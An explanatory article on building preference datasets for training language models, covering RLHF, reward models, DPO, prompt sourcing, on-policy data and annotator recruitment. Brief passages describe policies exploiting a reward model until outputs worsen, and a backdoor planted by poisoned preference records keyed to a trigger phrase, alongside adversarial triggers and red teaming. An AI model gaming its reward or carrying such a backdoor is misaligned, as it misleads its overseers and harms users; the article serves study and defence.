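# Collecting prompts, preferences and adversarial examples for training language models

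## What the data consists of and how training uses it

Preference data consists of records that one response to a request was better than another. Developers use these records and inputs that make a model fail to turn a language model into an assistant that behaves as they want.

The starting point is a pre-trained model, which has been adjusted to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens to pre-train its latest series. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. Predicting text well also doesn't make a model truthful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold.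 A developer wants the model to recognize the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

The training that follows is called post-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part that relies on preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three now familiar steps used to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. First, annotators (people whom a developer pays or invites to write prompts or judge responses) wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate these demonstrations. A prompt is whatever the model receives as input, whether a single request or a conversation so far. Second, the model produced several responses to each prompt in another set, annotators ranked them, and the team trained another model, the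 reward model, to give higher scores to the higher-ranked responses. Third, the model in training, called the policy, wrote responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

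The second step exists because judging is easier than writing. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives this as a core reason why the data works so well: both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. A single record is small. Here is an invented one:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
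| Prompt | My landlord has kept my deposit and won't tell me why. What can I do? |
| Chosen response | Write and ask for an itemised list of deductions, with a date for the reply. If nothing comes, small claims court is usually the next step, and you often don't need a lawyer for it. |
| Rejected response | Landlords may keep a deposit to cover damage. You should have taken photographs when you moved in. |

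The preference label records the annotator's judgment that the first response is better than the other, and sometimes how much better. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that response. The chosen response here doesn't mention the tenant's country, which determines the law that applies, and it might well have lost to a response that asked for the country. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from the label when every response in the comparison is wrong.

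### From comparisons to a score

A reward model has to turn thousands of these verdicts into one scale. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the model gives the probability that an annotator prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

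The function σ turns any gap, positive or negative, into a number between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' Elo points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Training starts from scores that are more or less arbitrary and corrects them record by record, so as to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the reward model scores the first deposit response 1 point above the second, it predicts that an annotator will prefer the first with probability σ(1), or 73%. If the label matches this prediction, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, reversing the label, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. With a gap of 3 points, the predicted probability is 95% and the two losses are 0.05 and 3.05. Training also corrects the scores more when the prediction is more wrong. With a 1-point gap,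 the reversed label produces a correction nearly three times as large as the correct label does.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. The records also hold no direct evidence about how responses to different prompts compare, because nobody asked annotators to compare them.

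A ranking can be split into pairwise comparisons. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, with each response appearing in eight of them. When the team shuffled the pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the problem.

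### Training against the score

Once a developer has a reward model, the reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no labels, because the policy writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts for this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses only the prompts from a public preference dataset in its reinforcement learning stage, without the attached responses and labels, and gets every score from an existing open reward model.

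A reward model only estimates what annotators would say, and errors in that estimate caused problems in early work on the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. But when the team gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to very long rallies.

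In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had trained only on demonstrations. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length. They also trained a series of policies increasingly hard against one reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until people tended to like summaries less when the reward model scored them higher.

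The standard defence is a penalty for drifting. The policy maximises

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become much more likely than it used to be needs a correspondingly higher score to pay for it. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

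Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same records can train the policy with no separate reward model at all. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the total is one. Rearranging that equation gives the score in terms of the policy, as β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in Bradley-Terry, which uses nothing but gaps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts what is left into the loss:

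loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, an implied gap of 1 means that this ratio has grown by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes in token probabilities can produce a change this large, because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of them. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and it was much simpler to run. However, the policy generates no responses during training, so it gets no feedback on any response outside the records.

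### Preference data beside rewards that a program can check

For some prompts, a program can check the answer, so nobody needs to compare responses. It can match the final answer to a mathematics problem against a reference, or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the RLHF objective and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on such rewards, or on scores against a written list of criteria, as a standard stage of post-training.

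Much of what people ask for has no answer that can be checked. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use is open-ended generation, such as advice, brainstorming and explanation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, where readers care about creativity, pace and plot, none of which a program can verify.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different kinds of reward. They trained copies of one small open model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. The starting model scored 71.6% on a mathematics test. A copy trained on mathematics problems with a checking program scored 79.8%, and a copy trained on chat prompts with a preference-based reward model and no reference answers scored 79.2%.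 On AlpacaEval 2, an open-ended chat test in which a judge compares each response with another model's, the starting model won 4.3% of the time, the mathematics-trained copy 29.9% and the chat-trained copy 61.2%.

The reward model does not explain all of that gap. When Yin and colleagues used it on the mathematics prompts, the chat score rose only to 34.3%, so the open-ended prompts mattered as well. The checking program also still gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems. The judge in the chat test was a language model, which may score the same kinds of answers highly as the reward model does, although the gap persisted on a second chat benchmark after a correction for length and formatting. Although the experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones, it is good evidence that checkable rewards alone leave much of the quality of conversation untrained.

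Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes paid workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's post-training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a training stage with verifiable rewards, followed by an RLHF stage built on human comparisons. One version of the RLHF stage hurt instruction-following so badly that the gains from the earlier stage never fully came back.

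Some developers, however, are moving away from the single Bradley-Terry score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses human comparisons to train a generative reward model, a language model that produces its judgment as text, arguing that such models generalise better and are harder for a policy to exploit. *DeepSeek-V4* goes further, reporting the use of programs that check responses on easy-to-verify tasks and, for the rest, a generative reward model that scores responses using written criteria and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". How far other leading developers have moved in this direction is unclear because, as Lambert notes, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

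### Adversarial training and the two kinds of trigger

Whatever the source of the reward, ordinary training improves the average reward over the prompts in the dataset. A failure that occurs on one prompt in a million hardly changes that average, and a collection of typical prompts may not contain it at all. Some failures matter even when they are this rare, because a single case does serious harm or because hostile users will search for them. For these failures, the important measure is worst-case performance, which is how the model behaves on the input it handles worst.

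Adversarial training aims to improve a model's worst-case performance. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, define it as finding inputs on which a model does especially badly and then training on them. An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or selects because the model fails on it, and deliberately searching for such failures is often called red teaming. The results can go into the same pipeline as the other data. For example, a prompt that drew out a harmful response can be stored with that response and a better one as an ordinary preference record.

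In one experiment, a filter became harder to fool without doing better on an ordinary test. Researchers trained it to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then retrained it on examples that had fooled it. On ordinary test stories, the first and last versions each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. But contractors using a rewriting tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first version and 26 minutes in the last.

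An adversarial trigger is text, sometimes a meaningless string, that makes a model misbehave when added to any of many different prompts. Attackers find these triggers by searching a finished model for weaknesses that nobody put there on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants by corrupting the training data, for instance with records in which the harmful response is always the chosen one when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The model then behaves normally until a user types the phrase. Researchers call that phrase a trigger too, which can cause confusion. Developers collect adversarial triggers to train against them, whereas defending against a backdoor starts with keeping the corrupted records out of the training data.

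## Choosing prompts and generating the responses to compare

Before annotators start, a developer has to choose the prompts and the responses to compare. The prompts determine the situations in which the model learns how to behave. The responses limit the preferences annotators can express, because annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown.

### Where prompts come from

Annotators can write the prompts themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's paid workers opened conversations with a model on any text-based task they liked and chose between two responses at each turn. Meta's annotators did much the same for Llama 2, a 2023 model family. A developer can use this method without having any users, and can ask annotators for whatever kinds of prompt the data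 lacks. But a few people then have to imagine what everyone else will need. At one stage, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data.

Product logs contain what people ask in practice, including the typos and missing context that a paid writer might clean up. But a company needs a product before it has logs, must tell users what it does with their prompts, and must remove personal details. Logs probably also under-represent the tasks the current model does badly, since people stop asking for help with them.

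Researchers without a product often turn to public collections of conversations. ShareGPT gathered conversations that ChatGPT users had published through a browser extension. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations recorded and released. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, took about 70% of its prompts from real conversations, using unreleased WildChat material that users had agreed to share. Consent is less clear for ShareGPT, because someone who publishes a funny exchange for friends hasn't plainly agreed to let a company train on it. They may also have left a name or a medical detail in it.

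Licensing is a separate difficulty because each conversation also contains text from a commercial model, and AI companies' terms often forbid customers to use such text to build a competitor. A developer can avoid part of this problem by keeping only the prompts and generating new responses, as Malik and colleagues did with 20 models.

Domain experts can write prompts that most users can't, such as a request to find the flaw in a proof or to reconcile two conflicting test results. They can also tell whether the answer is right, but they cost more. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vendor recruiting annotators for a Meta dataset set hourly rates from $28 to $90, depending on education and country.

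The cheapest way to get more prompts is to generate them with a language model. Bai and colleagues gave a large model about ten good human prompts at a time and had it continue the list. This produced 369,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, in addition to 137,000 from their workers' conversations, and the policy learned about equally fast from either kind. Zhang and colleagues found that their model's requests for help with writing or planning were often too generic, so they instructed it to add specifics, turning a "company culture statement" into one for a chain of luxury hair salons. They also instructed it to avoid politics, health and several other subjects. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the generated prompts contain nothing on some subjects that many people ask about.

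Little is known about how the leading developers now mix these sources. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, found that Anthropic's publications after the 2022 work give no further information on how the company selects prompts.

### How OpenAI built InstructGPT's prompt sets

OpenAI documented InstructGPT unusually well. The team needed prompts that gave instructions, but customers seldom sent such prompts to the original GPT-3. So Ouyang and colleagues started with annotators, who wrote three kinds of prompt:

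- any task they could think of, as long as the tasks varied;
- an instruction together with several example inputs and answers;
- a task based on a use that somebody had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

For the last kind, a separate worker first turned the applications into vague descriptions, so that nobody's business plan ended up in the data.

The team trained a first model on this material, released it in early 2021, and began collecting what customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Each time customers switched to an InstructGPT model, they saw an alert that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. The team left out traffic from finished products built on the models because it was harder to get informed consent there. The data therefore reflects people experimenting more than the public using an application.

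The team then cleaned the prompts in four steps. It removed duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening, which catches a customer who repeatedly submits one template with a different last line. It kept at most 200 prompts per user, though an appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organisation. The comparison set averaged about five training prompts per customer, so the limit can have affected only a few heavy users, who might otherwise have dominated the set.

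The team also divided the training, validation and test sets by user, so that no customer appeared in both training and test data. If it had divided them prompt by prompt, a test prompt could have been a near-copy of a training prompt from the same customer, and the model would have looked better at new requests than it was. Finally, the team filtered personal information out of the training prompts. The result was three sets of about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 training prompts:

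| Purpose of the set | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for the model to imitate | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning, with no human labels | 0 | 31,144 |

The annotators' share of the prompts falls from 89% to 20% to zero. The first figure overstates how much they wrote, because the team made several prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different examples. Annotators' prompts were also longer, averaging 437 tokens in the demonstration set, compared with 153 for customers' prompts.

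Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that prompts from real use are worth collecting. They trained copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections that recast academic language datasets as instructions. On customers' prompts, both copies did slightly worse than a model trained on the 13,000 demonstrations, a set nearly eighty times smaller. The team thinks this is because academic datasets favour tasks whose answers are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The test does favour InstructGPT somewhat, since its training and test prompts came from the same web page.

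### Balancing the pool and removing test questions

A pool of real prompts contains far more of some tasks than others. In InstructGPT's comparison set, 45.6% of prompts were requests to write something and 1.9% were requests to extract information from a text. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 19 extraction prompts, too few for a model to learn much from. Developers can avoid this with stratified sampling, which means sorting the pool into groups, for instance by topic and difficulty, and drawing a chosen number from each. They usually sort the prompts with a classifier. Malik and colleagues used one for topics and another model to rate the prompts, then checked by hand, and cut about 3,000 promising prompts down to 1,865.

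Prompts are harder to balance by difficulty than by topic, partly because researchers disagree about how much difficulty is good. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines five open preference datasets, finds that most of their prompts rate as medium or hard, and suggests that this emphasis may help training. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) tests the effect of difficulty more directly. It samples ten responses to each of the about 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public collection, and treats a low average reward as a sign of a hard prompt. Training on the hardest quarter gave win rates between 19% and 26% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with between 28% and 32% for the same number of easier prompts.

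This measure of difficulty is questionable because a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of a sample of the prompts. The result still makes sense, because if the model fails at a prompt every time, the chosen response in each pair is just the less bad of two failures. A developer who stratifies prompts by difficulty can include hard ones without letting them dominate the dataset.

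Developers have to remove prompts that contain questions from the tests they later use to measure their models. Public collections include such prompts because people paste test questions into chatbots. A model that has trained on a test question may answer it from memory. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, came with a toolkit for finding these overlaps. It looks for runs of eight tokens that a test question shares with a training prompt, and flags the question if these runs cover more than half of it. Malik and colleagues used the toolkit to compare their prompts with twenty widely used tests and make sure that none overlapped. This kind of matching misses paraphrased or translated questions.

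### Producing the responses

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token and then draws one, so it can write many responses to the same prompt. The temperature T controls how much they vary. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and at T = 1 the model draws them 80% and 20% of the time. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 it becomes 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the more likely token, so all its responses are the same and there is nothing to compare. At high temperatures the model picks more unlikely words, and its responses eventually stop making sense.

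Two responses sampled from the same model often differ only in wording, so Meta took each pair for Llama 2 from two different versions of the model, at varying temperatures. It showed annotators only two responses at a time so that the same budget would cover more prompts. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had shown annotators up to nine for InstructGPT. They sampled most of those responses from models trained only on demonstrations, and some from models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

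A developer can also filter responses before annotators see them. In best-of-k selection, also called rejection sampling, the model writes k responses, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues usually set k to 16. If the scores were perfect, the best of 16 would be in the top tenth of the model's output 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16), compared with 10% for a single response. Annotators then compare good responses with each other, which is the kind of comparison a reward model most needs in its training data. But the selection inherits the reward model's mistakes. If it overrates confident answers, for example, annotators will see few of the less confident ones that could have helped correct the error.

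*OffSeeker* (2026) describes the opposite approach, for an agent that carries out research tasks. The team had its model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts, and paired each of the two best with each of the two worst. This gave four pairs per task, and about 21,000 in total after the team dropped pairs with tied scores. Pairs of extremes leave less doubt about which attempt is better, but they provide little information about close calls.

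People can also improve on the model's best response. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta asked annotators to edit the response they had chosen, or to have the model revise it. Part of the data therefore ranks three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Editing can add text that the model would never have written by itself, but it takes much more of the annotator's time.

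### The model's own responses or someone else's

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as preference pairs from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Developers can instead reuse pairs that other models produced, often by pooling several public datasets. Reuse avoids the cost of collecting new judgments, which on-policy data requires whenever the model changes.

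The argument for generating responses with the policy itself is that its own faults need correcting. Suppose a tenant asks about a deposit the landlord has kept, and the policy habitually fails to ask which country the tenant lives in. A comparison between two responses that both ask will never expose the habit. A reward model also judges the policy's responses less reliably if it wasn't trained on similar ones.

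In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, improved in 10 of 14 settings after training on pairs of its own responses. When the team repeated the procedure with pairs from aya-3B, a smaller model, and changed nothing else, EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. Yet aya-3B had improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on those same pairs. The team concludes that the origin of the data, not its quality, makes the difference. That goes slightly beyond what this comparison shows, since responses that suit a 3-billion-parameter model may do little to improve one three times its size.

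Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could go significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had scored well on their benchmark. This supports the case only indirectly, because it concerns the reward model's base model rather than the source of the pairs. It does suggest that a developer can't rely on rankings alone to choose a reward model.

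However, a model's own responses aren't always the better choice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three small models with DPO, either on UltraFeedback's existing responses or on responses that the model itself had just written. One preference model labelled both kinds, so differences in labelling can't explain the results. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, after one round:

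| Model | Before training | After pooled responses | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive post-training, gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models' responses. Zephyr, which had trained only on demonstrations, gained more than twice as much from other models' responses as from its own. After that first round, Zephyr also gained more from its own responses, reaching 33.3% after a second round on them, compared with 23.8% after a second round on pooled responses. Phi-2's scores barely changed in any condition, and its figures may be little more than noise.

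Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, the model hasn't yet learned what people like and needs varied examples, which its own attempts are too limited to provide. In the second, it can produce good responses and gains more from fine distinctions among them. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that fresh preference data in general is limited by what the model actually produces, so it reshapes existing behaviour more than it adds new behaviour. Today's leading models are far larger than any in these experiments and have had much more training before preference training begins, so they are probably closer to Llama-3's position than to Zephyr's.

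In practice, developers combine the two. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixes it with existing datasets, which avoids the need for a judge throughout training. Meta started training Llama 2's reward models on public preference data while it was still collecting its own. It kept the public data because it saw no harm from it, and partly because it hoped the variety would make the reward model harder to exploit. About half of its 2.9 million available comparisons came from public datasets.

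### Collecting in rounds

Newly collected data becomes outdated because training on it changes the model, so developers usually collect data in rounds. Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had workers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on all the data. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They called the process "online", although they trained new models from the start in each round instead of continuing with the old ones.

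Their data came in three portions. The first had 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness between responses from an early model, the second had 52,000 from best-of-k selection, and the third had 22,000 from the weekly rounds. The first two portions also included comparisons from workers who were trying to provoke harmful responses. A reward model trained on all the data predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time on the first portion, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. As the responses improved, it became harder to predict which one people would prefer.

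Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of a model's responses, which could have made each round's pairs more alike. To counter this, the team used several versions of the model at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

The policies from the weekly rounds were clearly better, but they had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. The team therefore compared two policies trained with identical settings. One learned from the 44,000 comparisons in the first portion, and the other from a set of the same size with about 15,000 comparisons from each portion. Workers preferred the second policy.

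This shows that the improvement didn't come from quantity alone. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the winning mixture came from best-of-k selection. The workers also changed over the project, and Bai and colleagues suspect they got better at the job, which would have favoured the later data.

Meta did the same thing on a larger scale for Llama 2. Its annotators delivered 14 weekly batches, growing from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last and totaling 1,418,091. Meta collected new comparisons with the latest model before each round of tuning, to keep its reward models accurate on that model's responses.

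Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Over the 14 batches, they chose "significantly better" less often and "negligibly better" or "unsure" much more often. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81% of the clear cases in its own test set, but on only 55% of the negligible ones, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The reward model therefore tended to learn less from each new comparison than from earlier ones. Meta was also asking for harder prompts over the same period, so the improvement in the models may not explain the whole trend in ratings.

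Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds and discarded pairs that annotators had rated too similar. It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. This fits the evidence on pooled data, because a reward model can benefit from training on many kinds of response, while DPO adjusts the policy directly and needs pairs that resemble the policy's current outputs.

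### Preferences that nobody offered

All the methods so far use responses that models tend to write. Zhang and colleagues studied how much of what people want is missing from those responses. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people, with 3,000 chosen to represent the adults of each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast.

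For each prompt, people chose among four responses. One was the default response of the model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with two taking opposite sides and one balanced. Most sets of responses used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Averaging each person's choices placed them on both scales.

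People varied widely within every country but surprisingly little between countries. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, both open and commercial, and had GPT-4o place each answer relative to the balanced one. On responses the researchers labelled themselves, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time. In English, the answers from all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. The area these answers covered included only 41% of the people surveyed. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

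The 41% describes people's average positions on two scales, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike what models write. It also leaves out every occasion on which someone picked Llama's default response, which people did 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Including those choices shifts people's positions towards self-expression, where the default usually lay. Their positions stay evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational, though, so the gap between people and models on that scale remains.

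This affects preference data because annotators usually get at most four responses to compare. When each model wrote four independent responses at a temperature of 1, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because a model can choose its words more randomly and still express the same outlook.

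A short calculation shows why drawing more responses is a poor remedy. If each response has a probability p of being traditional, a set of n independent responses contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A figure of 15% for n = 4 corresponds to a p of about 4%. At that rate, reaching 60% would take 23 responses, which is more than an annotator can be expected to read for one prompt.

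Zhang and colleagues got a wider range of values from four responses by having the model write them together, with an instruction to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Averaged across the models, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction named none of these values, so the models could evidently already write such responses but rarely did so by default.

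If a kind of response never appears, no quantity of labels can make up for it. Suppose that an annotator's score for a response depends on its quality q and on how traditional it is, t:

r = w·q + v·t.

Training on comparisons uses only the gap between two responses, which is

r_A − r_B = w·(q_A − q_B) + v·(t_A − t_B).

If both responses are equally secular, t_A − t_B is zero and v disappears from the formula. The loss is then the same whatever the value of v, so training on the pair does not push v in any direction. A devout annotator and an atheist who agree about quality will give the same labels, and collecting more comparisons of this kind will not reveal the difference between them. DPO has the same limitation.

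The researchers confirmed this in training. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing dataset about people's values, and prepared three sets of responses: independent ones from one Llama model, the original ones from 21 models, and deliberately varied ones from the same Llama model. An AI judge then played an annotator who always preferred one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one. After DPO on the independent responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the version from before DPO on traditional values 49% of the time, which means it had learned nothing. The figure was 56% with the responses from 21 models and 81% with the varied responses from one model.

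Results for the other values and training methods mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt, where the varied responses did worse than those from 21 models. The same judge chose the labels and scored the outcome, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between the three sets.

Zhang and colleagues later used the method for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Deliberately varying the responses conflicts with the case for on-policy data, because annotators then compare responses that the model would seldom give by default. The dataset's design partly reconciles the two, since annotators saw three varied responses and one default response in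 the first turn of each conversation.

The method also leaves gaps. Four in ten sets still had no traditional response, and when the instruction asks only for diverse values, the values that appear depend on the model. A developer can name missing values in the instruction, but first has to learn from people which values are missing. The researchers did this in a smaller pilot study by letting participants write the answers they would have liked to receive.

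## Recruiting annotators and recording their judgments

Once a developer has prompts and responses, it needs people to compare them. It has to decide whom to recruit, how to test and instruct them, what form their answers should take and how to pay them. Anthropic and OpenAI described these choices in unusual detail in 2022, for early assistants, as did NVIDIA in 2025, for HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. All three found their annotators through other companies. Between them, they used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks; Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers; Scale AI, which sells training data; and Translated, a translation company.

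| | Anthropic | OpenAI | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 30 regulars and a larger occasional group | About 40 | More than 6,400, in 77 countries and regions |
| Recruitment channel | MTurk and Upwork | Upwork and Scale AI | Scale AI and Translated |
| Basis for selection | Quality of their writing | A four-part test | For specialist subjects, a degree, work experience or fluency |
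| Main source of prompts | The annotators themselves | OpenAI's customers | People who shared their chatbot conversations |
| Form of answer | Choice between two, with strength | Ranking of four to nine | Choice between two, with strength and reasons |

### Choosing and testing annotators

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did the least vetting. They invited US workers who held MTurk's "Masters" qualification, after informal spot checks suggested that the site's wider pool produced worse data. They then read the conversations of the roughly 20 people who supplied most of the data, and kept the workers who wrote sophisticated and varied ones. They didn't select workers by whether they chose the right response, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was much easier to check.

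The evidence for that guess is weak. When the researchers labelled some of the same comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, though they suspected the sample was poor. Still, the data was good enough to train a useful assistant.

The method of payment affected who supplied most of the judgments. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task, while Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour. The regular group had about equal numbers of workers from each site, but the MTurk workers took on more work, finished conversations faster and supplied 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay.

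OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them, partly because some customers' prompts were on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to:

- flag sensitive text, which the researchers had already flagged themselves;
- rank several responses to customers' prompts, which the researchers had also ranked;
- write responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
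- say for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The team looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tasks and a score of 6 on the third, but neither was a strict cutoff. The last question was a substitute for demographic information, which the team couldn't legally use in hiring.

A test like this favours people who already agree with the researchers, so the labels partly reproduce the researchers' judgment. It's also unclear how much difference the test made. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them and used their judgments only for evaluation. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did, and its members agreed with one another slightly more. But InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was so large that almost any group would probably have noticed it. Screening may matter more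 for the sensitive prompts the test covered.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues needed annotators who could tell whether a proof or a program was right, so they required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the 13 non-English languages. They argue that human specialists are still worth paying for because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring them despite having the strongest models. This evidence is indirect, since those companies may want specialists more for writing difficult tasks than for comparing responses.

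The requirements also changed where the annotators came from. About three-quarters of the science annotators came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The largest groups of code annotators were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%).

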